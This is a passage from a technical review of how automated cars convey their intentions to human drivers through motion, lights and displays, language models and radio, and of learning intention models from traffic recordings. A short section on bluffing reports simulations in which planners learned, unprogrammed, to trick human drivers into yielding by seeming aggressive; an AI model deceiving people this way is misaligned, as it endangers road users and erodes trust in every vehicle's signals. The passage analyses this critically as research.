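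*In the driver's mind* tested similar nudges on people deciding whether to overtake with an automated car coming towards them. It found no effect on how often they overtook or how quickly they decided, even when the oncoming car braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, slowing by 10 m/s. One explanation it considers is that people couldn't see the change at that distance.

A small change of speed may show a car's intention in a slow merge but not on a fast road, because the change is harder to see from far away. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 200 metres away and the closing speed drops from 50 to 40 m/s. The rate at which the car appears to grow changes by about 0.03 degrees per second. At 20 metres, a drop of only 1 m/s changes that rate by 0.26 degrees per second, about ten times as much.

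A car can also show its intention by moving sideways. Rettenmaier and colleagues tested an automated car that met a human driver at a narrow stretch of road. *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people got through faster and more safely when the car's signal included a sideways shift.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of drivers' intentions in recordings of left turns at a junction. Drivers who went first began steering and shifting sideways before the stop line. Drivers who yielded kept straight, entered the junction and only then turned. The team's planner first decides whether to go or yield, then generates only paths with the matching shape. It chooses among them using a reward learned from human drivers by inverse reinforcement learning. In simulation and in tests with people in a driving simulator,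 it expressed the car's intention better than the other planners tested.

Copying a convention has an advantage over maximising a legibility score, because other drivers already know how to read the convention. Drivers who go first may steer early just to save time, but steering early is still useful evidence that they intend to go first, as long as yielding drivers don't do it too.

### When a movement has several meanings

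A car may slow to let someone go first or because its planner is undecided. The planner can often remove this ambiguity by combining speed with position. Suppose a driver in the lane expects a yielding car to slow 80% of the time and a hesitant one 60% of the time. Seeing the car slow raises her estimate that it is yielding from 50% to only 57%. If the car also moves away from the line, which a yielding car might do half the time and a hesitant one 5% of the time, her estimate rises to 93%, assuming she treats the two cues as independent.

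A car that is only somewhat polite can take longer to reach agreement with another driver than a less polite one. Ren and colleagues gave their car a reward for doing what the other driver wanted and varied the weight of that reward. At the lowest weight, the car went first and the two sides took 43 time steps to agree. At a weight of 0.5, the car yielded, but agreement took 57 steps because its movements were a compromise between going and yielding. At 0.7, it yielded clearly and agreement took 20 steps. In another run, two identical cautious cars that only reacted to each other alternated between fast and slow and never agreed.

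A vehicle's abilities also affect what its movement means. Wang and colleagues simulated an automated car that overestimated tenfold how hard a heavy vehicle could accelerate and brake. The car took the heavy vehicle's slow acceleration as a sign of yielding, moved in and caused a collision.

Early signals are also risky when the car's intention can change. If the car signals that it will yield and then finds a better gap, the driver in the lane may already have started to speed up. A clear signal works partly as a promise, so the planner should account for the consequences of breaking it.

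### Bluffing

A planner that models what other drivers believe can also exploit those beliefs. In simulations by Ren and colleagues, a cautious car with no reward for courtesy tricked the other driver into thinking it was aggressive, and the driver yielded. Wang and colleagues report the same behaviour. Nobody programmed the planner to bluff; it found the strategy because each car planned on the assumption that the other would respond to how aggressive it seemed.

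In the persuasion example, once drivers learn that cars bluff, they still yield if three in seven non-urgent cars do it, because half the cars that edge over are urgent. If 60% of non-urgent cars bluff, only 42% of the cars that edge over are urgent, and drivers stop yielding to any of them, including those about to run out of road. Many automated cars could run the same software, so people might learn how it behaves quickly, and one company's bluffing could make every car's signals less credible.

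A designer could reward the car only when its movement brings the other driver's belief closer to the truth. Dragan and colleagues' score does this because it counts only the probability of the true goal.

### Training a car to be predictable

A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Its legibility is how quickly an observer can work out the goal from the motion. Cole (2026) draws this distinction in *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination* and hopes that training a car to be predictable will also make it legible.

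The master's thesis starts from Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that turns camera images into a chain of reasoning and a trajectory. It targets junctions without signals where several cars arrive together and each waits for the others. To the model's existing rewards it adds

$$r_{\text{social}} = -\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\left\|\,o'_j - f(o_j, a)\,\right\|$$

$N$ is the set of nearby vehicles, $o_j$ describes how the car and vehicle $j$ are moving relative to each other, $a$ is the car's action, and $o'_j$ is the situation one step later. The function $f$ is a small neural network that approximates what a neighbour would expect. The car loses reward when the outcome differs from that expectation. For each scene, the training method generates four trajectories, scores them and adjusts the model to favour those that score above the group's average.

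The idea is appealing because it needs no list of intentions and no psychological model of each driver. But Cole had not finished training the model when writing the thesis, so the thesis has no benchmark results for it. Checks on the reward showed only that it was stable and small, with an average penalty of about 0.02 per step.

The design also has two possible weaknesses. The network's inputs include the car's steering and throttle commands, which other drivers can't see, so a movement could be easy for the network to predict and still surprise a person. A stationary car is also very easy to predict, so four cars waiting for one another at a junction would all earn close to the best possible social reward. Any incentive to break the deadlock has to come from the other rewards.

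## Lights, displays, horns and language

When several cars have stopped at a junction and each is waiting for the others, there is no movement to read, but a dedicated device can still send a message. Researchers mostly test outward-facing lights and displays, called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), at moments when a car's movement doesn't make its intention clear. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, note that people usually infer a vehicle's intention correctly from its movement. Slowing down is the exception, because the car may be yielding, approaching cautiously or undecided.

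### What each device can convey

| Device | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Which way the car will move | Whether it will go before or after the other driver |
| Horn | That the car wants attention | Whether it is warning, complaining or claiming priority |
| Marker lamp | That software is driving | What the car is about to do |
| Light strip | One agreed message, usually "yielding" | Whom the car is yielding to |
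| Text or symbols | Who should go first | Which driver the message is for |

In the merge, an indicator would not help the lane driver predict whether the car will go in ahead of her or behind her, because it flashes in both cases. Her estimate would stay at 50%. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interact, Instruct to Improve* that honking and changes in lighting can provoke other drivers. A planner would therefore have to include the chance that a driver who would have let the car in closes the gap out of annoyance.

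Companies took an early interest in richer messages. MIT Technology Review's *New Self-Driving Car Tells Pedestrians When It's Safe to Cross the Street* describes how Drive.ai, then a start-up, planned to try text, sounds and lights from a roof-mounted unit. The company also planned to use movement, such as edging forward to signal another driver to give way.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) classifies such messages by what they reveal (the machine's current state, its reasons or its future plans), the timescale they concern (an immediate action, a short sequence or a long-term goal) and the sense they use (sight, hearing or touch). For example, a marker lamp reveals a current state, and the message "merging behind you" reveals a plan.

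The paper recommends revealing plans when uncertainty is high and giving only brief cues about the current state when time is short. In a merge, uncertainty is high and time is short, so the two recommendations conflict. The scheme helps designers spot options they have overlooked, but the paper reports no experiment on drivers, and its only example with a car is a route suggestion to the person inside.

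### Marker lamps in the 2026 rules

The new signal that regulators are closest to standardising shows only that software is driving. On 23 October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed letting manufacturers fit cyan marker lamps that light up when the occupants don't have to watch the road. The proposal calls for four to eight steady lamps, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground (EconoTimes, *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*, 2026). The lamps would be optional (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*), and trucks could carry them too (Garner-Bunch, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, 2026). The agency will take comments for 30 days after formal publication before it decides whether to adopt the rule.

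A United Nations task force is working on a stricter version. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft from an international group of lighting experts, would make turquoise lamps compulsory at the front and rear and forbid drivers from switching them on by hand. A September proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would ban flashing and turn off the marker lamp on whichever side an indicator is working. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the task force still has to settle several technical points, including which vehicles the rule should cover and how the lamps should work next to indicators.

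The September proposal justifies the lamps by public acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles, none of which concerns who goes first at a junction. The lamp shows other drivers what kind of driver they are dealing with, which is closer to a trait than an intention. That could work against the car. *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* (Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues, 2023) cites a large survey in China and South Korea in which people were more inclined to bully automated cars than human drivers.

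Colley and colleagues, following earlier research, used a slowly pulsing cyan band to mean "I am yielding", but cyan has also been proposed as a sign that a car is automated. If both uses reached the road, drivers would have to tell them apart by whether the light pulsed.

### A signal as an action in the plan

A planner can treat a signal as part of its action. Instead of choosing only a movement $u$, it chooses a movement and a signal $\sigma$ together. The other driver uses both to work out the car's plan $g$:

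$$P(g \mid u, \sigma) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid g)\,P(\sigma \mid g)$$

The formula assumes that, for a given plan, the signal and the movement are independent evidence. Her new belief may then change her own intention from $m$ to $m'$, so the signal also enters the transition rule for intentions. For a driver with intention $m$ and traits $\theta$ in traffic situation $q$, the planner looks for

$$\max_{u,\sigma}\; R(u) - k_\sigma + \sum_{m'} P(m' \mid m, \theta, q, u, \sigma)\,V(m')$$

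where $R(u)$ is the immediate reward for the movement, $k_\sigma$ is the penalty for using the signal and $V(m')$ is the value of continuing once her intention is $m'$. In practice the planner doesn't know $m$ or $\theta$, so it averages this over its belief.

Suppose the lane driver isn't yielding, and getting her to yield is worth 1. The figures for waiting and edging over come from the earlier merge examples, and those for the display are invented.

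| Action | Chance that she starts to yield | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Wait and show a request to merge | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Edge over | 20% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Edge over and show the request | 30% | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The display adds 0.07 to the value of waiting and 0.09 to the value of edging over, so it would help even if the car had no room left to edge over. The headlight flash in Hsu and colleagues' simulation was a signal of this kind that was easy to send.

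Signals are easy to send, which also makes them less reliable. Suppose an arrow means "I am going first", and half the cars that could show it will go even if challenged, while the other half will stop. If only the cars that will go show the arrow, another driver can be sure that a car showing it won't stop. But a car that would stop saves a few seconds whenever she believes the arrow, and loses nothing when she doesn't. A planner designed only to maximize its own car's progress would therefore show it every time. Once all cars do so, a driver who sees the arrow should still put the chance that the car will stop if challenged at 50%, the same as before she saw it.

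Movement is harder to fake than a signal, because a car that holds its speed towards a narrow passage uses up distance it may need to stop. If 90% of cars that won't yield hold their speed but only 30% of the others do, a driver who thought there was a 50% chance that a car wouldn't yield should raise her estimate to 75% when she sees it hold its speed.

This kind of bluffing is less likely with offers to yield, because a car rarely gains by inviting someone into its path. A false offer is more likely to come from an error or a change of plan.

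### What happened when drivers saw a display

*The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021) gives the clearest comparison of displays with movement. In a driving simulator, 31 people met an oncoming automated car where double-parked vehicles narrowed the road on both sides. The car slowed to yield or kept its speed to insist on going first. In some encounters it also showed an arrow on its front, green for yielding and orange for insisting. In others it moved one metre towards the edge of the road to yield or towards the centre to insist. Some encounters used both signals and some used neither.

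When the car yielded, people got through fastest with both signals, followed by the arrow alone, the shift alone, and neither. Adding the arrow to the shift significantly shortened the time people took to decide, but adding the shift to the arrow did not. The shift seems to have mattered more for safety, since nobody crashed in any ordinary encounter that included it, while a few people crashed in those without it. However, the car didn't react to the driver once it had signalled, so the crash counts are a better measure of how well people understood the car than of how often they would crash on a road.

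The experiment also tested when to signal. The car aimed to start signalling about 1.3 seconds before the driver would have to brake, the time people took to notice, decide and move a foot. A driver doing 50 km/h covers 19 metres in that time and needs another 48 metres to stop when braking gently at 2 m/s². At 30 km/h the two distances are 11 and 17 metres, so a signal that always starts at the same distance will be too late for some drivers. Even so, people had already braked before the signal in about half the encounters, and Rettenmaier and Bengler suggest signalling earlier.

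Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues studied the narrow passage on a test track, where 24 people drove their own cars. The "automated" car had a human driver hidden under a seat costume. A display on its grille showed bars spreading outwards to signal accelerating, bars merging to signal slowing, or nothing. Each person encountered each version three times.

| Display | Participant went first | Participant waited |
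|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 19 | 53 |
| Off | 32 | 40 |
| Slowing | 64 | 8 |

The differences are large, but the hidden driver also drove assertively with the first display and defensively with the last, so the counts reflect the combined effect of display and movement. People mentioned the display in about half of the reasons they gave for following the signal, and the experimenter had explained its meaning beforehand.

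Portouli, Nathanael and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment at junctions, described in *Effect of external HMI for automated vehicles (AVs) on drivers' ability*. Forty drivers met a car turning left across their own left turn. Those who saw a yielding signal kept a higher speed and finished the turn sooner than those who saw none. The two groups had performed alike when they met an ordinary car, so the difference probably wasn't due to one group generally driving faster.

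Colley and colleagues tested the same light band on drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Forty people took all three roles in virtual reality, without being told what the light meant. As drivers, they reached a junction where three cars were all turning left and German priority rules required each to wait for another. The band cut the time before they entered the junction from 15.05 to 13.79 seconds. It didn't significantly change how long pedestrians took. Cyclists, who already had right of way, took longer to reach the junction with the band (20.24 seconds instead of 18.84), perhaps because it drew their attention to a car they could otherwise have ignored.

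People in all three roles felt safer and trusted the car more with the light. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everyone, but the ratings support this better than the timings do. Because the car yielded in every test scenario, the study can't show whether people trusted the light too much.

A display may not be enough when the car does something people have never seen. In *Investigating the Effects of External Communication*, a virtual-reality study with 17 drivers, a display improved passing times at a deadlocked junction. In a second scenario, automated cars blocked a junction to keep it clear for an emergency vehicle, which confused the drivers and led to six accidents.

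### When the message changes

Rettenmaier and Bengler introduced a fault in the automated car at the end of their experiment. The road was now narrow only on the automated car's side, and the car began to yield 50 metres before the passage, showing a green arrow and moving to the edge of the road. At 30 metres it lost track of the oncoming driver, switched to the orange arrow, moved back towards the centre and drove on. All 31 participants reported noticing the change, but 15 of them crashed.

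The group's two earlier studies, which tested the display and the sideways movement separately, had crash rates of 95% and 97% in a similar failure. Changing both signals together may have helped, although the studies had different participants. *After you?!* (2020), one of the two earlier studies, also found that after such a failure, drivers took longer to pass and rated the display as less useful.

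Rettenmaier and Bengler conclude that a car should never change its manoeuvre after signalling. A planner should therefore treat a signal as a commitment. Before showing a green arrow to let another driver go first, it should check that the car can yield in every continuation of its plan. Afterwards, it should stop considering plans in which the car goes first. While the car is still following the first stretch shared by all branches of a contingency plan, it has not yet chosen between them, so its display should stay off. Committing to a signal makes the car less flexible, since it may have to wait for a driver who never takes up the offer.

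People may also accept a car's signal even when its movement contradicts it. In five of the test-track trials, participants felt that the car was coming too fast for one signalling that it was slowing, but they went ahead anyway.

### One message, several readers

Everyone in front of a car can see its display, including people the message isn't meant for. Suppose a car shows "go ahead" to one of two waiting drivers, and each independently has a 60% chance of thinking the message is for her. The intended driver goes alone 24% of the time, and both go 36% of the time.

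*Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (Avetisyan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) compared an external display with a message on the driver's windscreen. In virtual reality, 44 drivers turned left across an automated car's path at a junction with broken traffic lights. Both messages improved drivers' answers to questions about the situation, with no significant difference between them. But some of the questions were about facts that the message had just supplied, such as who had right of way, so the answers partly measured whether drivers had read the message.

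The drivers' speed is better evidence. When the automated car did not give way, drivers slowed more after the windscreen message than after the external one. They could tell that the windscreen message was for them, but the external one could have been for somebody else.

Showing a message on another driver's windscreen requires equipment in that driver's car. In *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information*, Li, Cheng and colleagues propose prompting all the drivers at a narrow passage at once, because external displays work best when nothing blocks the view.

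Careful wording can reduce the problem without new equipment. An automated car can display "I am stopping", which is true for everyone who sees it, instead of an instruction like "Go ahead", which may send someone into the path of a vehicle the car hasn't seen.

### The Actor-Reasoner

A car with a fixed set of messages can announce its plans but can't take in a reply. Fang and colleagues tried to change this with a large language model, which can read and write ordinary language. Their Actor-Reasoner system has two parts that run in parallel.

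The Reasoner is a version of the language model Llama 3. It receives the vehicles' positions and speeds, and anything the other driver has said aloud. It infers whether that driver means to yield or rush, classifies the driver's style as aggressive, conservative or general, and writes a message for the car's display. The Reasoner is too slow to control the car because each round of reasoning takes 2.6 seconds, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 39 metres.

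The Actor controls the car from memory. During training, the Reasoner interacted with simulated drivers of various styles, and the system saved each situation with the Reasoner's action, except when the action proved unsafe or inefficient. On the road, the Actor searches the part of this memory that matches the human driver's style. It finds situations with similar positions and speeds, then copies the action from the one whose written description fits best.

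The full system avoided both collisions and deadlocks in every simulated merge and in 94% of junction encounters. Searching a single memory for all styles lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points on average, while removing the drivers' spoken messages lowered it by 5. At a junction with three human-driven cars, the system drove faster than both a game-theoretic planner and a rule-based one, and 1% of its encounters were dangerously close, compared with 2% for the game-theoretic planner and 3% for the rule-based one.

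None of these comparisons removed the display, so they don't show whether its messages helped. The system also acts on a single guess about the driver, although Fang and colleagues describe the problem as a POMDP and let drivers switch between yielding and rushing. A planner that tracked the probability of each intention could hedge when neither was clearly more likely.

The team then tried the system on a closed test site in Shanghai, with human drivers who spoke their intentions aloud. In the one case the paper describes in detail, the other driver arrived first and at a higher speed. The Reasoner classified him as aggressive, and the display read "I will be Slower". He stopped anyway and said he would be slower. The display changed to "I will be Faster", and the automated car went first.

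The system handled a real change of mind. Reversing the message was safer here than in Rettenmaier and Bengler's experiment because the other driver had already stopped. But the system relies on drivers doing what they say and on receiving their exact positions by radio. It couldn't count on either on an ordinary road, where most drivers also wouldn't have a microphone connected to the other car.

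### Radio between vehicles

Two automated cars can share their plans by radio, without displays. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, simulated a merge in which an automated car on the motorway sends its intention to another on the ramp. They define an intention as a limited set of actions that the sender commits to: hold its course, change lane, speed up or slow down. The car on the ramp learns how to merge in each case through reinforcement learning.

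With information about the motorway car's intention, all five training runs produced a crash-free policy for every intention. Without it, one run in five failed when the motorway car held its course, and one or two in five failed when it slowed down. Five runs are few, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A merging car that receives the information that the other will slow can go in ahead of it at full speed, while one without that information learns to drop in behind.

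A radio transmitter in a human-driven car can report the car's position and speed, but not what the driver intends to do. She may not have decided yet, and if she has, she can still change her mind. Her indicator is the closest thing to a radio message about her plans, and it works only if she remembers to use it.

### Whether cars need displays at all

Early researchers studying automated cars assumed that pedestrians needed eye contact or some replacement for it. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues say that later studies largely disproved this for ordinary encounters, where people rely on how the vehicle moves. They cite a real-world experiment in which pedestrians did not need a display when the car's movement was clear.

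Movement also has the advantage that drivers don't have to learn a code, because they already shift sideways to offer or claim space. Drivers need to see a display clearly and agree on what it means. On the test track, direct sunlight made the display harder to see, and during a snowstorm the researchers had to wipe snow off it after every trial. Eleven of the 24 participants wanted colours, but they disagreed on whether a colour should show what the car was going to do or tell the other driver what to do.

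The main argument for displays is that they seem to save time in narrow passages and deadlocks. Drivers in Colley and colleagues' study saved a little over a second on a journey of about 22 seconds. That is worth having if the light is cheap, but hardly a reason to make it compulsory. Most of the experiments also compared a display with a car that made no other deliberate signal, the comparison most likely to favour the display. In the exception, by Rettenmaier and Bengler, the car was already signalling by moving aside, and the arrow still helped people decide faster.

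A display seems worth adding to a car whose movements already make its intentions clear, but it is a poor substitute for clear movement. Designers could test the car with its display switched off to see whether people understand its movements alone.

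## Learning intention models from traffic recordings

Many of the planners described above use driver models with numbers that engineers chose by hand, such as how often a yielding driver drops back or changes her mind. Recordings of real traffic could provide better numbers, since they give the position of every car in view several times a second. But they don't show what any driver meant to do, and more footage only partly makes up for that.

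### One path, several explanations

Suppose a recording shows a car braking gently for a second or two beside a vehicle on a ramp. The driver may be yielding, preparing to take the next exit, or restoring the large gap she prefers because the car ahead has slowed. Yielding and exiting are intentions and a preference for large gaps is a trait, but all three produce the same braking.

If $x$ is the path, $\theta$ the driver's traits and $m$ her intention, then

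$$P(x) = \sum_{\theta}\sum_{m} P(\theta)\,P(m \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid m, \theta)$$

A recording provides an estimate of only the left-hand side. Many combinations of the terms on the right add up to the same total, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one is correct. Statisticians call such a model "not identified".

The junction that Li and colleagues simulated shows why this matters to a planner. Half of its drivers yield 90% of the time and the other half 10%, so half of all encounters end in yielding. At a hypothetical second junction, every driver yields with probability 50% in every encounter. If each driver appears only once, recordings from the two junctions look the same apart from small differences in speed. But a driver who has just yielded to somebody else will yield again with probability 82% at the first junction and 50% at the second.

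Following each driver through several encounters would distinguish traits from intentions, but drone recordings rarely track drivers for that long. In highD, a set of German motorway recordings, the average track lasts 14 seconds (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021, *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*). In his later thesis, Siebinga searched highD for similar scenes and found that drivers differed in which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. A recording can't show how much of this variation comes from traits, how much from intentions and how much from something the camera didn't capture.

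The switching probability is even harder to estimate. A driver who drops back and then closes the gap may have changed her mind, or may never have meant to yield and only eased off the accelerator for a moment. A model in which drivers are erratic but never change their intentions can fit her path about as well as one in which they drive steadily and sometimes change them.

### Labels taken from the ending

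Researchers can't ask the recorded drivers what they intended, so they often label an encounter by how it ended. The lane-change study with 36 Californian conflicts partly did this. These labels miss any intention that a driver abandoned before the end. An engineer who estimated the switching probability from them would get zero, because no label changes during an encounter.

Outcome labels also make early evidence look weaker than it is. If 50 of 100 drivers mean to yield at first and 10 of them change their minds, the labels group those 10 with the 50 who never meant to yield. If, as in the earlier filter example, drivers drop back at 80% of observations while they mean to yield and at 20% otherwise, this mixed group drops back at 30% of observations early in the encounter. A model trained on the labels would estimate that an early drop back is 2.7 times as likely from a yielding driver,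 when the true ratio is 4.

Some reversals of intention are missing from the data. Siebinga and colleagues identified lane changes by looking for cars that crossed a lane marking, which excludes drivers who started to move over but changed their minds before crossing it. They mention aborted lane changes as a category that a more detailed study could add.

Drivers rarely negotiate closely with each other. Wang and colleagues argue in their review that in most driving, such as keeping to a motorway lane or turning left on a protected green light, people respond to the road and hardly interact. Only three of highD's 60 recordings include a merging lane.

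### What the main datasets hold

| Dataset | Contents | Faults that matter for intention models |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 45 minutes of traffic on each of two Californian motorway stretches, plus two city streets | Fixed cameras, with larger position errors than drones |
| highD | 60 drone recordings from six German motorway sites, each covering about 416 metres | Few merges, short tracks, accelerations worked out from speeds |
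| INTERACTION | About 16 hours of roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries | Few sites, no record of indicators or of where drivers were looking |
| Waymo Open Motion | 103,354 clips of 20 seconds, or about 574 hours | Heavy smoothing, short clips, no new driving since 2021 |

The persuasion model in *Pride and Prejudice* is based on lane changes from NGSIM. Researchers have checked NGSIM mostly against smoothed versions of its own data, which can expose physically implausible motion but can't show where the cars really were. highD is more precise, but Siebinga and colleagues found forward accelerations of up to 20 m/s² in it, about twice the acceleration of a falling object. No ordinary car can accelerate that fast, so the 20 m/s² value is probably a tracking error.

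Waymo's clips come from the sensors of its own test cars. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared them with footage from a helicopter that followed driverless taxis around Phoenix in 2023. Behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range found in the clips when cars set off from traffic lights, followed one another or changed lanes. In particular, the clips contained too few short gaps between cars and too little abrupt braking.

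Zhang and colleagues caution that smoothing may explain only part of the difference, because the clips date from before 2021 and come from several cities, and the taxis' software had changed since then. The study also set out to compare automated driving, so it is indirect evidence about the people nearby. Smoothing is still a concern for anyone studying reactions, because Waymo's software estimates a car's position at each moment from sensor data taken before and after that moment. This can spread a sudden stop backwards in time, so that a driver seems to start braking slightly before the event that made her brake.

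The clips are also short, and Waymo cuts them to nine seconds for its interaction prediction contest. If an intention lasts ten seconds on average, many clips will contain no change of intention, and few will show what led up to a change.

### Why a completed merge usually had a gap

Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the driver behind a gap (the "follower") is to make room for a merging car, and has a recording of 100 such encounters.

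| Follower before the merge | Encounters | Other car merged | Other car held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already making room | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Not making room | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The other car merged 58 times, and in 54 of those cases, or 93%, the follower was making room. The human drivers merged because they saw a gap opening, so an automated car that merges does not necessarily have a 93% chance of finding room. If it merged in all 100 encounters, whatever the follower was doing, and nobody reacted, it would find room in only 60 of them.

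The theory of causality separates the two figures by notation:

$$P(\text{room} \mid \text{merge}) = 0.93, \qquad P(\text{room} \mid do(\text{merge})) = 0.60$$

The first describes the merges that people chose to make. In the second, $do$ means that something outside the scene forces the merge, as happens when a planner tries out a manoeuvre that a human driver wouldn't have chosen. If a clean merge scores 1 and moving in on an unwilling driver scores −10, merging has a positive expected score when the probability of room is above 91%. A planner using the first figure would expect a score of 0.24 and merge, but its average score would be −3.4.

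Followers may react to the merging car. If a quarter of the 40 unwilling followers braked for it, the true figure would be 70%. But the only evidence of how they react comes from the four cases in the recording where somebody merged anyway.

An analyst who can see everything that influenced the merging driver can correct for it:

$$P(\text{room} \mid do(\text{merge})) = \sum_z P(\text{room} \mid \text{merge}, z)\,P(z)$$

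where $z$ is whatever both drivers were responding to. In the example, $z$ is whether the follower was already dropping back, which a camera can record. It probably won't record a nod, a raised hand or a follower who is looking at her phone. If the four bold drivers moved in because they had caught the follower's eye, their success says little about a car that can't do the same.

Collecting more data does not remove this bias. With a million times as many encounters, the share of merges that had room would still be 93%, just measured more precisely.

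### Predictors that react to the future

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes training a network to predict what another agent will do if the self-driving car takes a given action. During training, the network receives the true future path of one car and learns to predict another's. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that this teaches the network what the second driver tends to do when the first car is observed taking a path, which can differ from how that driver would react if a self-driving car chose the same path.

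They show the error with two simulated cars, each approaching a crossing point from 15 metres away. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. Both normally follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and the one due to arrive later gives way, so the robot car would usually wait. In the plan being tested, the robot car instead accelerates hard to 10 m/s.

In ordinary runs, a car in the robot's position accelerates like that only when the other car happens to have slowed down. A forecast that conditions on the plan therefore predicts that the human always yields and that the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues made the robot car carry out the plan regardless, some drivers didn't yield, and those who did began braking much later than predicted. The size of the effect means little because the simulated drivers are very erratic, with random accelerations of around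 4 m/s², but the mechanism would be the same with calmer drivers.

Their remedy starts from the requirement that a driver's predicted actions over the next two seconds must not depend on what the automated car will do four seconds from now, because the driver hasn't seen it yet. They tested whether Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, meets this requirement on nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. They split the test car's six-second future into three parts and measured how much each part helped to predict other road users' first two seconds, using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the inputs.

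The second and third parts of the car's plan together contributed about 63% as much as the first part, though they should have contributed nothing. Their information leaked in through the network's latent variable, a hidden quantity that the network uses to choose among possible futures. The network had computed this variable from the car's entire plan. Once Tang and colleagues cut that connection, the later parts contributed almost nothing, and the average error of the best forecast stayed at 1.61 metres.

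The leaky version did better on another common measure, which scores the whole predicted distribution. A contest using this measure would therefore rank the leaky version higher, even though it is more dangerous to plan with.

Closing the leak of future information is only a minimum requirement, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't account for a glance or a wave that the camera missed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that feeding an action into a predictive model doesn't by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took. To identify that response, a designer has to state and defend causal assumptions.

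*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) makes one such assumption. Its planner predicts what a driver would do if the automated car weren't there, then attributes any difference from the driver's actual behavior to the car. The paper acknowledges that the driver may instead be braking for someone three cars ahead. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison at their simulated junction, where they can run the traffic without the automated car and train a predictor on the result. On a real road, the same encounter can't be recorded both with and without the automated car.

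### Fitting a reward to recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward weights that make a driver's recorded path most likely, without labeling the driver's intentions. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) included the speed that other people lose because of a driver's moves, and found that leaving interaction out made the model less accurate. This is some evidence that recordings reflect drivers' courtesy. However, a driver who changes her mind is still modeled as one with unusual preferences.

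Siebinga and colleagues tested how well such a model reproduces real driving. They rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' planner, with features for speed, lane position, road edges and nearness to other cars, and fitted it separately to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left in highD. The fitting failed for 2,302. Each of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers then drove through the same scene used to fit its weights, with perfect knowledge of where the neighbouring cars would go.

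| What the simulated driver did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had done | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

None of the people had crashed or left the road. The identification problem is again one cause of the simulated drivers' crashes. When a person moves into a busy lane, she passes through the zone that the model treats as too close to another car. With these features, the fitted reward can explain her path only by wrongly implying that she doesn't much mind being close to other cars. A simulated driver with that reward has no reason to change lane, so it stays in its lane and hits the car in front.

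Even the simulated drivers who did change lane left a smaller safety margin than people do. At the speed they were closing on the car ahead as they crossed, they would have hit it in roughly two seconds, compared with about five for people.

The model had the advantage of perfect knowledge of the neighbouring vehicles, but it planned only five video frames ahead. That is a fifth of a second, far too short for a plan to include the benefit of overtaking a lorry. Siebinga and colleagues list this as a limitation. They attribute much of the model's poor performance to features based on distance, and recommend replacing them with ones closer to how people judge risk, such as time to collision. The result is strong evidence against this model, but weaker evidence against inverse reinforcement learning in general.

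Their method of testing may be more useful than their conclusion. They first check whether the model chose the right manoeuvre, then how it carried it out. An average distance error would have hidden many of the crashes, since a car that hits another may be only a metre or so from where it should have been.

### Letting a network find its own categories

A neural predictor can learn categories of behaviour without labels. It assumes that a latent variable $z$ with a limited number of values lies behind each path $y$, given the scene so far $s$:

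$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,P(y \mid s, z)$$

Training adjusts both terms to make the recorded paths as likely as possible. After training, one value of $z$ may produce paths that drop back, and another may produce paths that close the gap.

The categories don't necessarily correspond to intentions. If braking differs more between lorries and cars than between yielding and non-yielding drivers, the network improves its score most by using $z$ to separate lorries from cars. An engineer who wants the probability of yielding has to inspect the paths that each value of $z$ produces and label that value. In Trajectron++, the network also draws $z$ once and then generates the whole path from it, so $z$ behaves like an intention that never changes.

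These networks may also learn little about interaction. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much other road users contributed to the accuracy of three leading predictors on standard benchmarks, and found that the contribution was close to zero. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had the same average error, 0.49 metres, with or without information about neighbouring road users, and a road user pasted in from another scene helped about as much as a real neighbour did.

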